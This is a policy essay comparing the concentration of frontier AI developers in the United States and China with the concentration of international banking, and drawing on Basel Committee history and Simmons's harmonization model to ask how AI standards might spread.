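# Concentration of frontier AI developers in the United States and China, and what it means for spreading AI standards

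## Who sets the rules for global banks and for frontier AI developers?

A frontier developer is a firm that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the best current capability. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Almost all such firms have their headquarters in one of these two countries, so two governments hold most of the legal power over how firms build and release the most capable models. Other governments also have an interest in these models, because their citizens use them and would suffer some of the harm if something went badly wrong. No world body can give orders to the firms, but these governments can help write voluntary international standards, which lawyers call "soft law". Such standards don't have the force of a treaty and work only if states or firms adopt them.

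Cross-border finance has long centred on New York and London. Since the 1970s, central bankers from the largest financial centres (places where firms from many countries do much of their cross-border business) have agreed common rules for international banks. Many states that had no part in writing those rules later adopted them. The spread of a standard to states and firms beyond those that wrote it is called diffusion.

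### Home states and host states

HSBC is a bank headquartered in London, with large subsidiaries in Hong Kong, continental Europe and North America. According to HSBC's *Pillar 3 Disclosures at 30 June 2026* (2026), a regulatory filing, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the group as a whole and sets its capital and liquidity requirements. Local supervisors directly regulate each banking subsidiary. The United Kingdom is therefore HSBC's home state, the state where a firm has its headquarters and whose law applies to the whole firm. Hong Kong and the United States are host states, where a foreign firm sells or operates. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, uses nearly the same test in its statistics. It assigns a banking group to the country of the authority that supervises the whole group, typically the country of its headquarters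 (BIS, 2024).

The Basel Committee's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024), the accepted minimum standards for supervising banks anywhere, set out how home and host supervisors divide the work. Under Principle 12, the home supervisor applies its standards to everything the group does worldwide. It visits the foreign offices and can make the group close one if local supervision is too weak for the risks there. Under Principle 13, the host supervisor has the narrower job of holding foreign banks' local operations to the same standards as domestic banks. The home supervisor also convenes a "college" for each large cross-border bank, in which home and host authorities share information.

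OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco and sells access to its models in Italy, so under the same scheme the United States is its home state and Italy is one of its host states. American law can apply to the company's laboratories, staff and unreleased models, while Italian and EU law applies mainly when OpenAI offers something to people in Italy.

The host country probably has less control over a developer like OpenAI than over HSBC. A foreign bank's subsidiary is a separate legal company with its own capital and local managers, and the host can inspect it or take away its licence. A developer can serve Italian customers from computers in another country. Some banks work in a similar way. Hardy, McGuire and von Peter (2024), in *International finance through the lens of BIS statistics*, distinguish "multinational" banks, which lend through affiliates in host countries, from "international"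 banks, which lend abroad mainly from the home office. Their standard example of the second type is Japanese banks, which OpenAI resembles more than it does HSBC.

### How an international bank standard becomes law

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is the main body that writes bank standards. Its page on *Organisation and governance* lists 45 member institutions, all central banks or bank supervisors, from 28 jurisdictions. Russia is one of the 28, though its central bank has lost access to the meetings. Under its *Charter*, the Committee publishes a draft standard, normally takes public comments for 90 days, and decides by consensus. Its standards have no legal force, and it has no authority over any state. But its members have committed to write each standard into domestic law through their own rule-making by an agreed date, and to apply it to their banks. They may go further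 than the standard but should not fall short of it.

HSBC's capital shows how a number travels along this path. A bank's capital is, roughly, money from its owners and certain long-term investors that can absorb losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators compare it with the bank's assets after weighting them for risk, so that a risky loan counts for more than a safe one:

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

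The first Basel Accord, of 1988, set minimum capital at 8% of risk-weighted assets (Blom, 2011, *Banking on the public*). HSBC must meet that minimum because Article 92 of the UK Capital Requirements Regulation now requires it. The PRA adds 2.5 percentage points specifically for HSBC, and several buffers bring the total requirement to 15.8%. HSBC reported capital of $178.8 billion at the end of June 2026, or 19.7% of its $906.4 billion of risk-weighted assets.

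Nobody can make a member keep to the timetable, and several have missed it. The last part of Basel III, the package that followed the 2008 financial crisis, was due on 1 January 2023. HSBC reports that Hong Kong brought the final rules into force two years late, in January 2025. The EU brought most of them into force at the same time but postponed the part on market risk (losses from changes in market prices) until 2027. Britain's version starts in 2027, except for one element, which starts in 2028. American regulators had still not issued final rules in mid-2026. Across the countries where HSBC has banks, local rules may follow any of four generations of the Basel standard.

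Estimates of overall compliance differ because they count different things. The Basel Committee found that by the end of September 2025 the revised rules on credit risk and operational risk were in effect in around 80% of member jurisdictions, and those on market risk in nearly 40%. In *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall*, the trade publication Risk.net counted only jurisdictions with every revised standard fully in place, which was about a third. Turkey and India had none of the revised rules in full effect. In *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026), the Committee's oversight body said about 75% of members had implemented the reforms or would shortly. Progress has been slow, but most members have adopted most of the rules, even though they are costly and no outside authority could impose them.

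Part of the explanation may be that members grade one another in public. The Committee publishes a dashboard showing which standards each member has adopted, and separate reports on whether each member's rules match the agreed text. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has a broader membership that includes finance ministries as well as central banks, supervisors and the bodies that write international financial standards. It coordinates work across these fields to prevent gaps between them. Its decisions are not binding either, and it describes its method as "moral suasion and peer pressure". Under its charter, member jurisdictions commit to implement international standards and undergo periodic peer reviews.

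Bank standards have also spread well beyond the Basel Committee's members. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank use the Core Principles to assess a country's financial sector, even if the country isn't a member. Three days after sanctions on Iran were lifted in January 2016, its central bank governor promised to adopt the latest international standards (Jones, 2020, *Regulatory interdependence in global finance*). Iran had no say in those standards, but the governor wanted foreign banks to deal with Iranian banks again. Drawing on eleven countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, Jones also finds that very few regulators in poorer countries adopt the whole package. Some adopt selected parts, and some still use the much simpler rules of the 1980s.

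### How rules reach an AI developer

OpenAI faces rules of several kinds, and they do not form a sequence as the bank rules do.

A frontier AI developer's home state can pass laws, issue orders and control exports. Other states can set conditions for selling in their territory. The most ambitious example is the EU AI Act, which covers general-purpose models offered in the EU, wherever the provider is based.

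Governments also issue joint declarations. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The declaration created no duties for firms, and no signatory committed to enacting a specific rule by a set date.

Finally, developers make their own commitments, sometimes at a government's prompting. The most prominent recent case is a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight, reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia attended the White House meeting,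 according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The accord matters even though it is voluntary. The Basel standards are voluntary too, and developers have more reason to keep a promise to a government that can legislate against them than to one that can't. Open Magazine reports that Washington is considering giving the agreement legal force. If it does, pledges by several of the world's leading developers will have become binding law inside a single home state, with no host state taking part.

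AI so far lacks the middle step of the banking process, in which the authorities that supervise the firms agree on a minimum standard and commit in advance to enact it. A new committee could take on this step, but whether it would work as the Basel Committee does would depend on its members.

### Most states are only hosts

Most Basel Committee jurisdictions have international banks of their own. Hardy, McGuire and von Peter find that banks from 15 home countries account for the bulk of cross-border banking. All of these countries except Taiwan have authorities on the Committee, and they make up half of its jurisdictions. Several of the other members, such as Singapore, Sweden and South Africa, are home to banks with sizeable foreign business, while a few, such as Luxembourg and Mexico, mainly host foreign banks. Large international banks are also spread across regions. The Basel Committee's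 *Highlights of the Basel III monitoring exercise as of 30 June 2025* (2026) drew on data from 101 large internationally active banks. Its analysis of the rules' impact included 85 of them, of which 28 were from Europe, 13 from the Americas and 44 from the rest of the world.

A state that is both home and host has a reason to want other states to comply. If Britain makes HSBC hold more capital, HSBC's lending becomes more expensive, and a bank from a laxer country can undercut it, perhaps even in London. If that other bank then fails, some of the losses occur in Britain. Economists call a cost that one state's rules impose on others an externality. Britain can address both problems by getting the other country to adopt the same rule, and it can offer its own compliance in exchange. The same reasoning can also delay new rules. The PRA postponed part of its market-risk rules to 2028 because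 it did not know what the EU and the United States would do.

Of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, two, the United States and China, are home to nearly all frontier AI developers. Countries such as Italy and Kenya can endorse a standard for training frontier models, but they have no frontier developers to apply it to. Because their endorsement doesn't constrain any company of their own, it gives the United States and China little reason to reciprocate. They still have a strong interest in the outcome, since the externalities affect them too. The reciprocal interest that holds the Basel Committee together exists in AI mainly between the United States and China, which are strategic rivals.

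Jones calculates that more than 150 countries together hold less than a tenth of the world's liquid financial assets, and nearly all of them are outside the Basel Committee. But a regulator in Ghana still has Ghanaian banks to supervise, so when it adopts a Basel standard, some banks change what they do. If a hundred states without developers adopt a standard for frontier training, perhaps no developer will change anything, whereas adoption by the United States and China alone would cover almost the whole industry. Counting the states that adopt a standard is a reasonable first measure of its spread in banking, but it could be quite misleading for AI.

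### Two questions, four answers

Are AI standards easier or harder to spread when a few home states control a few firms? Can the size of the European Union's market make up for its lack of leading developers?

People who think concentration helps argue that a standard needs the agreement of only two governments to bind nearly every firm that matters. Those who think it hinders reply that either government can block the standard, and that each will hesitate to restrain its own developers while the other's remain unrestrained. A third view is that a large market can give a government influence even if it has few developers of its own, because firms want European customers and may find it cheaper to follow European rules everywhere than to build a separate product for Europe. A fourth view is that neither concentration nor market size is enough, because the United States and China may be able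 to spread standards but unwilling to do so, and the EU may be willing but not powerful enough. On this view, standards will spread only if other states find another source of leverage or the United States and China come to see a common interest.

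## How concentrated is frontier AI compared with finance?

A large part of the world's financial trading happens in London and New York, and most of the biggest international banks have their headquarters in a handful of countries. These two measures of concentration give quite different numbers, but frontier AI is more concentrated than finance by both.

### Where trading takes place

Every three years the BIS coordinates a survey of trading in currencies and in interest rate derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on interest rates. In April 2025 authorities in 52 jurisdictions collected figures from more than 1,100 banks and other dealers. The United Kingdom had about 38% of currency trading, the United States 19%, Singapore 11.8% and Hong Kong 7%, according to BIS's *OTC foreign exchange turnover in April 2025* (2025). Trading in interest rate derivatives was more concentrated,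 with 50% in the United Kingdom and 24% in the United States, according to BIS's *Global FX trading hits $9.6 trillion per day in April 2025* (2025). These figures are preliminary (BIS released the final ones in June 2026) and cover whole countries, so they slightly overstate the shares of London and New York.

Britain has 38% of world currency trading, according to BIS, which divides each country's figure by the sum of all the national figures. Dividing Britain's $4,745 billion a day (Bank of England, 2025) by the world total of $9.6 trillion would give almost half, but this overstates Britain's share. When a dealer in London trades with a dealer in New York, both countries report the trade, while the world total includes it only once.

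Rankings of financial centres show a closer contest. The Global Financial Centres Index rates 117 cities on their business environment, workforce, infrastructure, financial sector and reputation. In the September 2026 edition, New York came first, followed by London, Hong Kong, Singapore and Shanghai, according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai Returns as Top Five Global Financial Center After Four Years* (2026). Six of the top ten were in Asia and the Pacific, and none was in the European Union. In the previous edition, only one rating point separated each of the top four from the next, according to Z/Yen's *Global Financial Centres Index 39* (2026). But the index measures how attractive a city is for financial business, so a city with a fraction of London's trading can score nearly as well.

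### Where the largest banks are based

The FSB publishes a yearly list of "global systemically important banks", whose failure could damage the world's financial system. The Basel Committee scores large banks on their size, cross-border business, links to other financial firms, complexity, and how hard they would be to replace. A bank's score is roughly its average share of the world total across these five categories, and a bank that scores about 1.3% or more goes on the list. Listed banks must hold extra capital equal to between 1% and 3.5% of their risk-weighted assets, with HSBC required to hold 2%.

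The FSB's 2026 list of global systemically important banks, published on 25 November, has the same 29 banks as the 2025 list, according to Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026). The names appear in the FSB's *2025 List of Global Systemically Important Banks (G-SIBs)* (2025), and the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* sorts them by country. The United States has eight, China five, France four, Britain and Japan three each, and Canada two. Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland have one each.

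A single number makes it easier to compare this list with AI. The effective number of home states is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. If five states had equal shares it would be exactly five, and it falls as one state pulls ahead of the others. For the bank list:

sum of squares = (8² + 5² + 4² + 3² + 3² + 2² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) ÷ 29² = 131 ÷ 841 ≈ 0.156

effective number of home states = 1 ÷ 0.156 ≈ 6.4

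So the list is about as concentrated as one divided equally among six or seven states. Changing how the banks are weighted or grouped doesn't alter the result much. Weighting each bank by its extra capital requirement, so that JP Morgan counts for more than Deutsche Bank, gives 5.7. Treating the seven French, German, Dutch and Spanish banks as having one home, because the European Central Bank supervises them all, gives 5.2. Including more banks has a larger effect. The Committee's main sample of about 80 large banks has around nine effective homes, and it includes more banks from China than from the United States.

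### Computing power and models

Developers need very large numbers of specialised chips to train and run frontier models. In July 2026 an independent scientific panel set up by the United Nations published its first report. The panel put the American share of computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at 75% and the Chinese share at 15%, and found that companies from these two countries develop almost all leading general-purpose models (UN News (2026)). If the remaining 10% is treated as one block, then:

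sum of squares = 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.595

effective number of home states = 1 ÷ 0.595 ≈ 1.7

Treating the rest of the world as one block barely changes the result, which would still be 1.7 if that 10% were split among a hundred countries.

The shares may be older than the report. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the same 75% and 15% as of May 2025. A lot of computing power has come into use since then, and it's unclear how that has changed the split.

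Another way to measure concentration is to add up the computing power used to train particular models, sorted by the developer's country. Poleg does this in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, using a database from the research group Epoch AI, and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. This count is closer to the idea of a home state, because it assigns computing power to the developer's country even when the chips are elsewhere. But it leaves out every model without a published or estimated figure, and leading developers now rarely disclose how much computing power they use.

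Counting models gives a similar result. According to Segal, the United States produced 40 notable models in 2024, China 15 and Europe three, or 1.8 effective homes if Europe counts as one. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 has 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). If the two counts use the same definition, China has gained a lot of ground on the United States.

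"Notable" is a lower bar than "frontier". Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, as measured by its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. By the strictest definition, frontier AI has only one home country.

### How far behind are the others?

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months, with an average of seven, according to Epoch AI. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on the index (Epoch AI). The best open-weight models are currently Chinese, so four months is a reasonable guess at the gap between the two countries. The gap could be smaller if a Chinese developer has a better closed model.

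These estimates are less precise than they look. The frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace eight points would take seven months rather than four. Part of the difference may come from how developers release models. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that new models arrive in jumps and rarely match an earlier rival's score exactly. The estimated lag therefore depends on whether an analyst compares a Chinese model with the American one just above it, the one just below it, or a smooth line through all of them.

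The AI Index puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, which Caixin Global describes as near parity. When models improve quickly, a developer can be several months behind and still have a product that most users would find almost as good. For a regulator worried about dangerous new abilities, the lag in months is probably more useful than the performance gap, because it shows roughly how long an ability stays in one country.

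### DeepMind, Mistral and Cohere

Three well-known developers complicate the claim that frontier AI has two home states. Google DeepMind has its headquarters and many of its researchers in London, but it belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, which is based in California. DeepMind's home state is therefore the United States, and Britain is a host state with an unusually important laboratory. Epoch AI lists Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash as an American model. Poleg's method can give a different result because it divides each model equally among the countries that the database associates with it, so a joint American and British model would count half for Britain.

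This choice has a large effect when only the leading developers are counted. Segal names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of AI innovation. If all three count as American, the effective number of home states is one. If Google's models count as British, it is 1.8. That would exaggerate Britain's position, since Alphabet controls the money and much of the computing power from its headquarters in California.

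Mistral, based in Paris, and Cohere, based in Toronto, are both independent companies. France invited Mistral to the G7 summit in June 2026 alongside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), but an invitation isn't evidence of technical rank. Neither Mistral nor Cohere has had a model at the top of Epoch AI's index, and on a strict definition neither is a frontier developer. They still show that France and Canada have people who can train large models, which would matter if the frontier became cheaper to reach.

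| What is counted | Sorted by | Largest shares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency trading, April 2025 (BIS) | Place of business | UK 38%, US 19% | 4 to 5 |
| Interest rate derivatives, April 2025 (BIS) | Place of business | UK 50%, US 24% | About 3 |
| Systemically important banks, 2026 (Yicai Global) | Home state | US 28%, China 17% | 6.4 |
| Power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers (UN News) | Country | US 75%, China 15% | 1.7 |
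| Notable AI models, 2024 (Segal) | Home state | US 69%, China 26% | 1.8 |
| Models at the frontier since 2023 (Epoch AI) | Home state | US 100% | 1 |

### Places of business and homes of firms

BIS sorts currency trades by the location of the sales desk, so when a Deutsche Bank employee in London sells dollars to a Dutch pension fund, it records the trade as British, even though the bank's home state is Germany. Britain has 38% of currency trading but only three of the 29 banks on the FSB's list. Singapore and Hong Kong together have almost a fifth of currency trading and no bank on the list. China has five banks on the list, but the mainland isn't among the four largest places for currency trading.

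New York and London are mainly places where firms from many countries trade with each other. About 63% of currency trading is between parties in different countries. American dominance in AI is different because the headquarters, most of the senior staff and most of the computing power belong to American firms. A French bank that wants a large currency business would find it hard to stay out of London, but a French developer can train a model and find customers without an office in San Francisco. Computing power is the closest thing AI has to a financial centre, because a developer in one country can rent machines in another.

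Britain's power over finance therefore comes largely from hosting many foreign banks, whereas American power over OpenAI and Anthropic comes from being their home state. This makes the popular comparison between Silicon Valley and the City of London a loose one. For questions about home-state control, the bank list is the better comparison, and by that measure AI is three to four times as concentrated as banking.

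### Will the concentration last?

Concentration in finance has changed little in recent years. Britain's share of currency trading was the same in 2025 as in 2022, and the FSB's list has had the same 29 banks for three years. But other countries can still become home to major banks. China's four largest banks joined the list one after another between 2011 and 2015, and a fifth followed in 2023, according to *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026) from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. Going from one listed bank to five took about twelve years, and the banks had the support of state ownership and an enormous domestic market.

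Some analysts expect AI to spread out too. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from a Brussels research centre, argues that private power in AI is more contested than policymakers tend to assume. (Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that gave the project support or input.) The report accepts that frontier models seem concentrated in a few mostly American firms, but finds strong competition and a more fragmented industry beyond them. It argues that AI may become a commodity, with buyers treating rival models as interchangeable and choosing on price. No developer would then have much power over its customers. CERRE adds that this isn't guaranteed and may depend on policy.

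CERRE's argument is about the number of powerful firms. Even if it is right, the number of home states could stay the same. Ten equal developers in California would be a far more competitive industry than three, but the effective number of home states would still be one. Cheaper models help users in other countries, many of whom already run Chinese open-weight models, but using a model doesn't make a country home to its developer.

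The London think tank Chatham House makes a case that is more directly about states. It describes four trends that could produce a "multipolar" industry:

- Governments are spending heavily on military AI, and some of the money and skill could spill over into civilian firms in places such as South Korea, Ukraine and the EU.
- AI companies are working more closely with their own governments and armed forces, which may help smaller countries concentrate their limited resources.
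- Many governments want to depend less on foreign technology, even if the domestic alternative is more expensive or less mature.
- Investors may lose patience with the cost of frontier models, after large American technology companies spent more than $300 billion on data centres and other infrastructure in 2025. A fall in the market could shift attention to cheaper, open-source models.

Chatham House calls its conclusions "inevitably speculative". It expects smaller countries to do better in the races to spread AI through the economy and find new uses for it than in the race to build the most capable models. The first three trends seem likely to produce more firms that apply AI, and perhaps more national models of moderate ability. Only a sharp fall in investment would clearly weaken the leaders at the frontier, and Chatham House notes that governments might step in to prevent one.

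There is also evidence that the leaders are pulling further ahead of everyone else, though not of each other. Segal puts American private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024. The AI Index for 2026 gives a figure of $285.9 billion, which is well over twice as much if the measure is the same. Segal argues that countries such as Japan and India may never catch up if frontier models continue to need huge amounts of energy, computing and capital, and if AI systems can help to build their successors. Talent is spread more evenly, as China trains close to half of the world's top researchers, but Segal says the United States attracts the most talented of them.

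Suppose the EU built up 20% of the computing power among the largest AI supercomputers, while the American share fell to 65% and the Chinese share stayed at 15%. Even this huge achievement for Europe would raise the effective number of home states only from 1.7 to 2.1. To match the bank list, at least seven states would need a substantial share, which seems very unlikely within the next few years. A third home state is easier to imagine, particularly if frontier progress slows and followers have time to catch up.

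## How did New York and London spread their bank rules?

Two countries started the capital standard that most of the world now uses, even though banking is spread across the equivalent of six or seven equal-sized home states. In January 1987 American and British regulators announced a common way to measure whether a bank had enough capital. By the end of that year the other members of the Basel Committee had accepted a version of it, and within a decade so had most other countries. By contrast, American regulators helped negotiate the final part of Basel III in 2017 but still hadn't enacted it at the start of December 2026, and the EU and Britain postponed parts of their own rules while they waited for the United States.

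### Simmons's two conditions

In *The International Politics of Harmonization*, the political scientist Beth Simmons (2001) explains when and how a rule made in a dominant financial centre will spread. She starts from the size of the United States and, to a lesser extent, the United Kingdom in world finance. When she wrote, about 85% of currency trades involved the dollar, American shares made up nearly half the value of the world's stock markets, and more than 550 international banks operated in London. An American or a Briton had chaired the Basel Committee for 19 of its roughly 27 years.

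The United States is large enough to make financial rules for its own reasons. Simmons calls it "hegemonic" in finance, meaning that it would lose more by giving up a rule it wants than by trying to change everyone else's. Her model therefore assumes that American regulators adopt a rule because of some problem at home and keep it even if other countries refuse to follow. Two conditions then determine what happens.

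The first condition is whether other countries' regulators have an incentive to copy the rule. They do if the new rule makes other places look risky, or if copying it helps their firms enter the centre's markets. They have the opposite incentive if the rule drives business towards whoever refuses to adopt it. Economic sanctions have this effect, because as more countries stop trading with the target, the remaining sellers can charge more.

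The second condition is how much harm the centre suffers if others don't copy the rule. Simmons expects the centre to spend political effort up to the value of that harm. If only a few countries cause it, the centre can make a deal with each of them or threaten them directly. If the harm could come from anywhere, an international body that watches everyone will probably take less effort.

Simmons uses no equations, but the core of her argument fits into two lines. Let *g* be a foreign regulator's net gain from copying the rule, *e* the harm to the centre if it doesn't, and *p* the cost to the centre of enough pressure to change its mind:

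if *g* > 0, the foreign regulator copies the rule without pressure

if *g* < 0, it copies the rule only under pressure, which the centre will apply if *p* < *e*

So when copying the rule is profitable, the harm to the centre doesn't affect whether the rule spreads, only how much the centre helps, for example by paying for training.

Simmons puts one area of financial regulation in each of the four possible cells:

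| | Refusal harms the centre a lot | Refusal harms the centre little |
|---|---|---|
| **Others have an incentive to copy** | *Bank capital.* Market incentives spread the rule. An international body with many members gives information and technical help. | *Accounting rules for selling shares.* Market incentives spread the rule. International bodies are weak and mostly lend legitimacy. |
| **Others have an incentive to refuse** | *Money laundering.* The rule spreads only through political pressure. A strong international body monitors countries and punishes them. | *Sharing information about securities fraud.* The rule hardly spreads, and any spread comes from politics. International bodies are weak. |

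### How the four areas compare

The money-laundering case shows how hard it is to spread a rule that other countries don't want. In 1986 the United States was the only country where money laundering was a crime. Countries such as Switzerland and Liechtenstein earned a lot from bank secrecy, and tighter American rules made their secrecy more valuable. In response, Congress passed a law in 1988 that allowed the president to cut foreign banks off from the American payment system if they refused to record cash deposits above $10,000. This was about as strong a threat as a financial centre can make, but it achieved very little. The Treasury opposed it, and officials feared that foreign governments would retaliate against American banks or that foreign banks would find another way to clear dollars.

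Industrialised countries then created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989. Its members inspect one another's laws, and its penalties range from a critical letter to expulsion. For several years, Turkey was the only member that hadn't made money laundering a crime. It changed its laws after the group sanctioned it. Most industrialised countries eventually made money laundering a crime, but despite heavy pressure from the United States, few copied the American system of reporting every large cash transaction.

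The United States did not need such a campaign to spread its accounting rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, required foreign companies to restate their accounts under American rules before they could list their shares in New York. When the German carmaker Daimler-Benz did so, its 1993 profit of 615 million marks became a loss of 1.8 billion. Other European companies followed, because the money they could raise in New York was worth the trouble. Simmons expected the international accounting body to produce rules close to the SEC's. Later events fit her model less well. The EU made international standards compulsory for its listed companies from 2005, and since 2007 the SEC has accepted accounts prepared under them.

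Simmons admits that information sharing fits her model worst. The model implies that regulators would do little to help one another with fraud cases, but by the end of 1997 American regulators had more than 90 agreements with foreign counterparts. She concludes that she had underestimated the harm to the United States, and that two-way agreements were an easy remedy. The British bank Barings collapsed in 1995 after building up huge positions on exchanges in Singapore and Osaka, and no single regulator had seen their total size. The next year, 49 exchanges and clearing houses signed a joint agreement to share information. This is roughly what Simmons would expect once regulators saw hidden trading losses as a danger to the whole system.

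That explanation also shows a weakness in the model. Simmons says that nobody has a good way to measure the harm in advance, so an analyst can move a case to a different cell once the result is known. She also has only one case for each cell. The same two countries are dominant in all four, so her evidence can't show whether a rule would spread faster or slower if power were more evenly divided. It does show that equally dominant countries can have very different success with different rules.

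### From a debt crisis to the 1988 Accord

Simmons traces the American interest in bank capital to the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when many mortgage lenders failed. An earlier debt crisis also played a large part. In August 1982 Mexico announced that it couldn't keep up payments on its foreign debt, and several other countries soon had the same problem. The nine largest American banks had lent developing countries more than twice their own capital.

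The Reagan administration asked Congress for more money for the International Monetary Fund, which was lending to the debtor countries. Many members saw this as a bailout for careless banks. Congress approved the money in November 1983 but attached the International Lending Supervision Act, which required regulators to set minimum capital levels and to encourage other governments to do the same.

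Capital is expensive for a bank because shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do. Japanese banks operated with much less of it, and by the late 1980s they had more than a third of international lending. If American regulators made only their own banks raise more capital, those banks would probably lose more business to Japan.

The Basel Committee had already been comparing its members' capital rules, but the members couldn't agree on what should count as capital. German officials wanted a narrow definition, limited mainly to shareholders' money. Japanese officials wanted to include gains on the large shareholdings in other companies that their banks had bought long ago at low prices.

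The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England went ahead without the others. In January 1987 they published a joint proposal with the other American bank regulators. The proposal set a common definition of capital and a risk weight for each class of asset. It also covered off-balance-sheet items, such as guarantees, which can cause losses even though they don't appear among a bank's loans.

Staying out would have let Japan's banks keep their low costs at home, but it could have hurt their plans to grow in New York and London, where regulators could judge their applications by a standard they might not meet. Other banks might also have started to treat them as risky partners. Japan could instead join while the details were still open and negotiate the best terms possible. According to Simmons, some accounts say that concern about meeting American and British standards led Japan, Germany and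 France to accept the framework with only minor changes.

One change that was very useful to Japan let banks count 45% of the unrealised gains on their shares towards the requirement. If a bank had bought shares for ¥10 billion that were now worth ¥110 billion, the ¥100 billion gain counted as ¥45 billion of capital. The rule was generous while Japanese share prices were rising, but it became a serious problem after the market peaked at the end of 1989, because falling prices reduced the banks' capital just as their borrowers were getting into trouble.

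The Basel Committee published its draft in December 1987 and the final Accord in July 1988. Banks had to reach a capital ratio of 7.25% by the end of 1990 and 8% by the end of 1992.

At least half of the capital had to be "Tier 1", mainly shareholders' money and published reserves. The rest could include weaker forms, such as certain long-term debts and Japan's unrealised gains. There were only a few risk weights. Loans to the governments of industrialised countries had a weight of 0%, loans to those countries' banks 20%, home mortgages 50% and loans to businesses 100%.

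Suppose a bank had $100 billion of assets, with $40 billion in American government bonds, $20 billion in loans to European banks, $20 billion in mortgages and $20 billion in business loans. Then:

risk-weighted assets = (40 × 0) + (20 × 0.2) + (20 × 0.5) + (20 × 1) = $34 billion

required capital = 34 × 0.08 = $2.72 billion, including at least $1.36 billion of Tier 1

If the whole $100 billion were in business loans, the bank would need $8 billion of capital. The weights were crude, because a loan to a very safe company needed as much capital as a loan to one close to bankruptcy. The Committee has since spent much of its time trying to measure risk better. But by the end of 1993, the large international banks of the main industrialised countries were all above the minimum, often by a wide margin.

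### How the rule spread beyond the Committee

By 1994, according to a BIS survey that Simmons cites, all 129 countries covered had some kind of capital requirement, and 92% reported using risk weights like those of the Basel Accord. She thinks these figures may be too high but that they reflect a real wish to follow the Committee. Some countries may also have reported rules they didn't enforce, since enforcing a rule is much harder than reporting it.

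Simmons attributes the spread to reputation. A bank that lends to a foreign bank can't easily tell how sound it is, so it looks for signs, such as whether the bank follows a well-known capital standard. The head of Australia's central bank said in 1995 that without such rules a country's banks risked "being perceived as somewhat inferior institutions". Once New York and London had chosen a standard, looser rules could make a country's banks look weak, and few banks could win enough business with lower prices to make up for that. This is why Simmons doesn't expect a "race to the bottom", in which countries keep loosening their rules to attract business.

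More recent evidence from poorer countries mostly supports Simmons's model. Jones finds that regulators and large banks there adopt international standards partly to improve their reputation with foreign investors and regulators. She also finds that politicians hope to attract foreign capital, and that officials pick up ideas from international policy circles. Simmons's model doesn't account for this last influence, because it assumes that regulators respond only to gains and losses.

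It's also hard to separate market incentives from political pressure. Simmons says markets had much more influence than governments, but several of her examples come from the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998. Indonesia, South Korea and Thailand all adopted Basel-style targets while borrowing from the IMF, and all the rescue plans discussed the Basel standards. Indonesia promised to raise its banks' capital from 4% at the end of 1998 to 8% a year later, at an estimated cost of nearly 15% of its GDP. Its government wanted to regain investors' trust, but it might not have chosen this schedule if it hadn't needed the loan.

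### Four explanations of the Accord

Scholars disagree about why the 1988 agreement happened, and in particular about whether it was good for everyone who signed it.

Ethan Kapstein, in *Resolving the Regulators' Dilemma* (1989), emphasises leadership and shared knowledge. Each regulator wanted safe banks but didn't want to handicap them against foreign rivals. Kapstein argues that the debt crisis helped persuade central bankers that capital was too low and should depend on risk. The United States and Britain then led the effort to turn these ideas into a rule. He is right that the ideas mattered, since the two countries couldn't have agreed so quickly without them, and Britain had already used risk weights for several years. But shared knowledge doesn't explain the timing very well. The Committee's members had talked for years without agreeing on a definition of capital, but settled the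 matter within months of the American and British announcement.

Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argue in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998) that the Accord was mainly a way to shift costs to foreign banks. American politicians had to satisfy banks that didn't want to lose business and voters who were angry about the bailout. An international rule allowed them to do both, because Japanese banks would bear the costs too. On this view, Japan would have preferred no agreement, but the American and British proposal forced it to choose between joining and being treated as an outsider in the two most important financial centres.

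This account explains the American interest in Japan well, and the Accord lists fairer competition among international banks as one of its aims. The evidence that costs moved to Japan is weaker. In a 1996 study in the *Journal of Finance*, John Wagster followed bank share prices through the events leading up to the Accord. Shareholders in Japanese banks gained about 32% in total, which suggests that investors didn't expect the new rules to hurt those banks. Perhaps American politicians tried to shift the costs and Japanese negotiators largely prevented it, mainly by securing the 45% rule.

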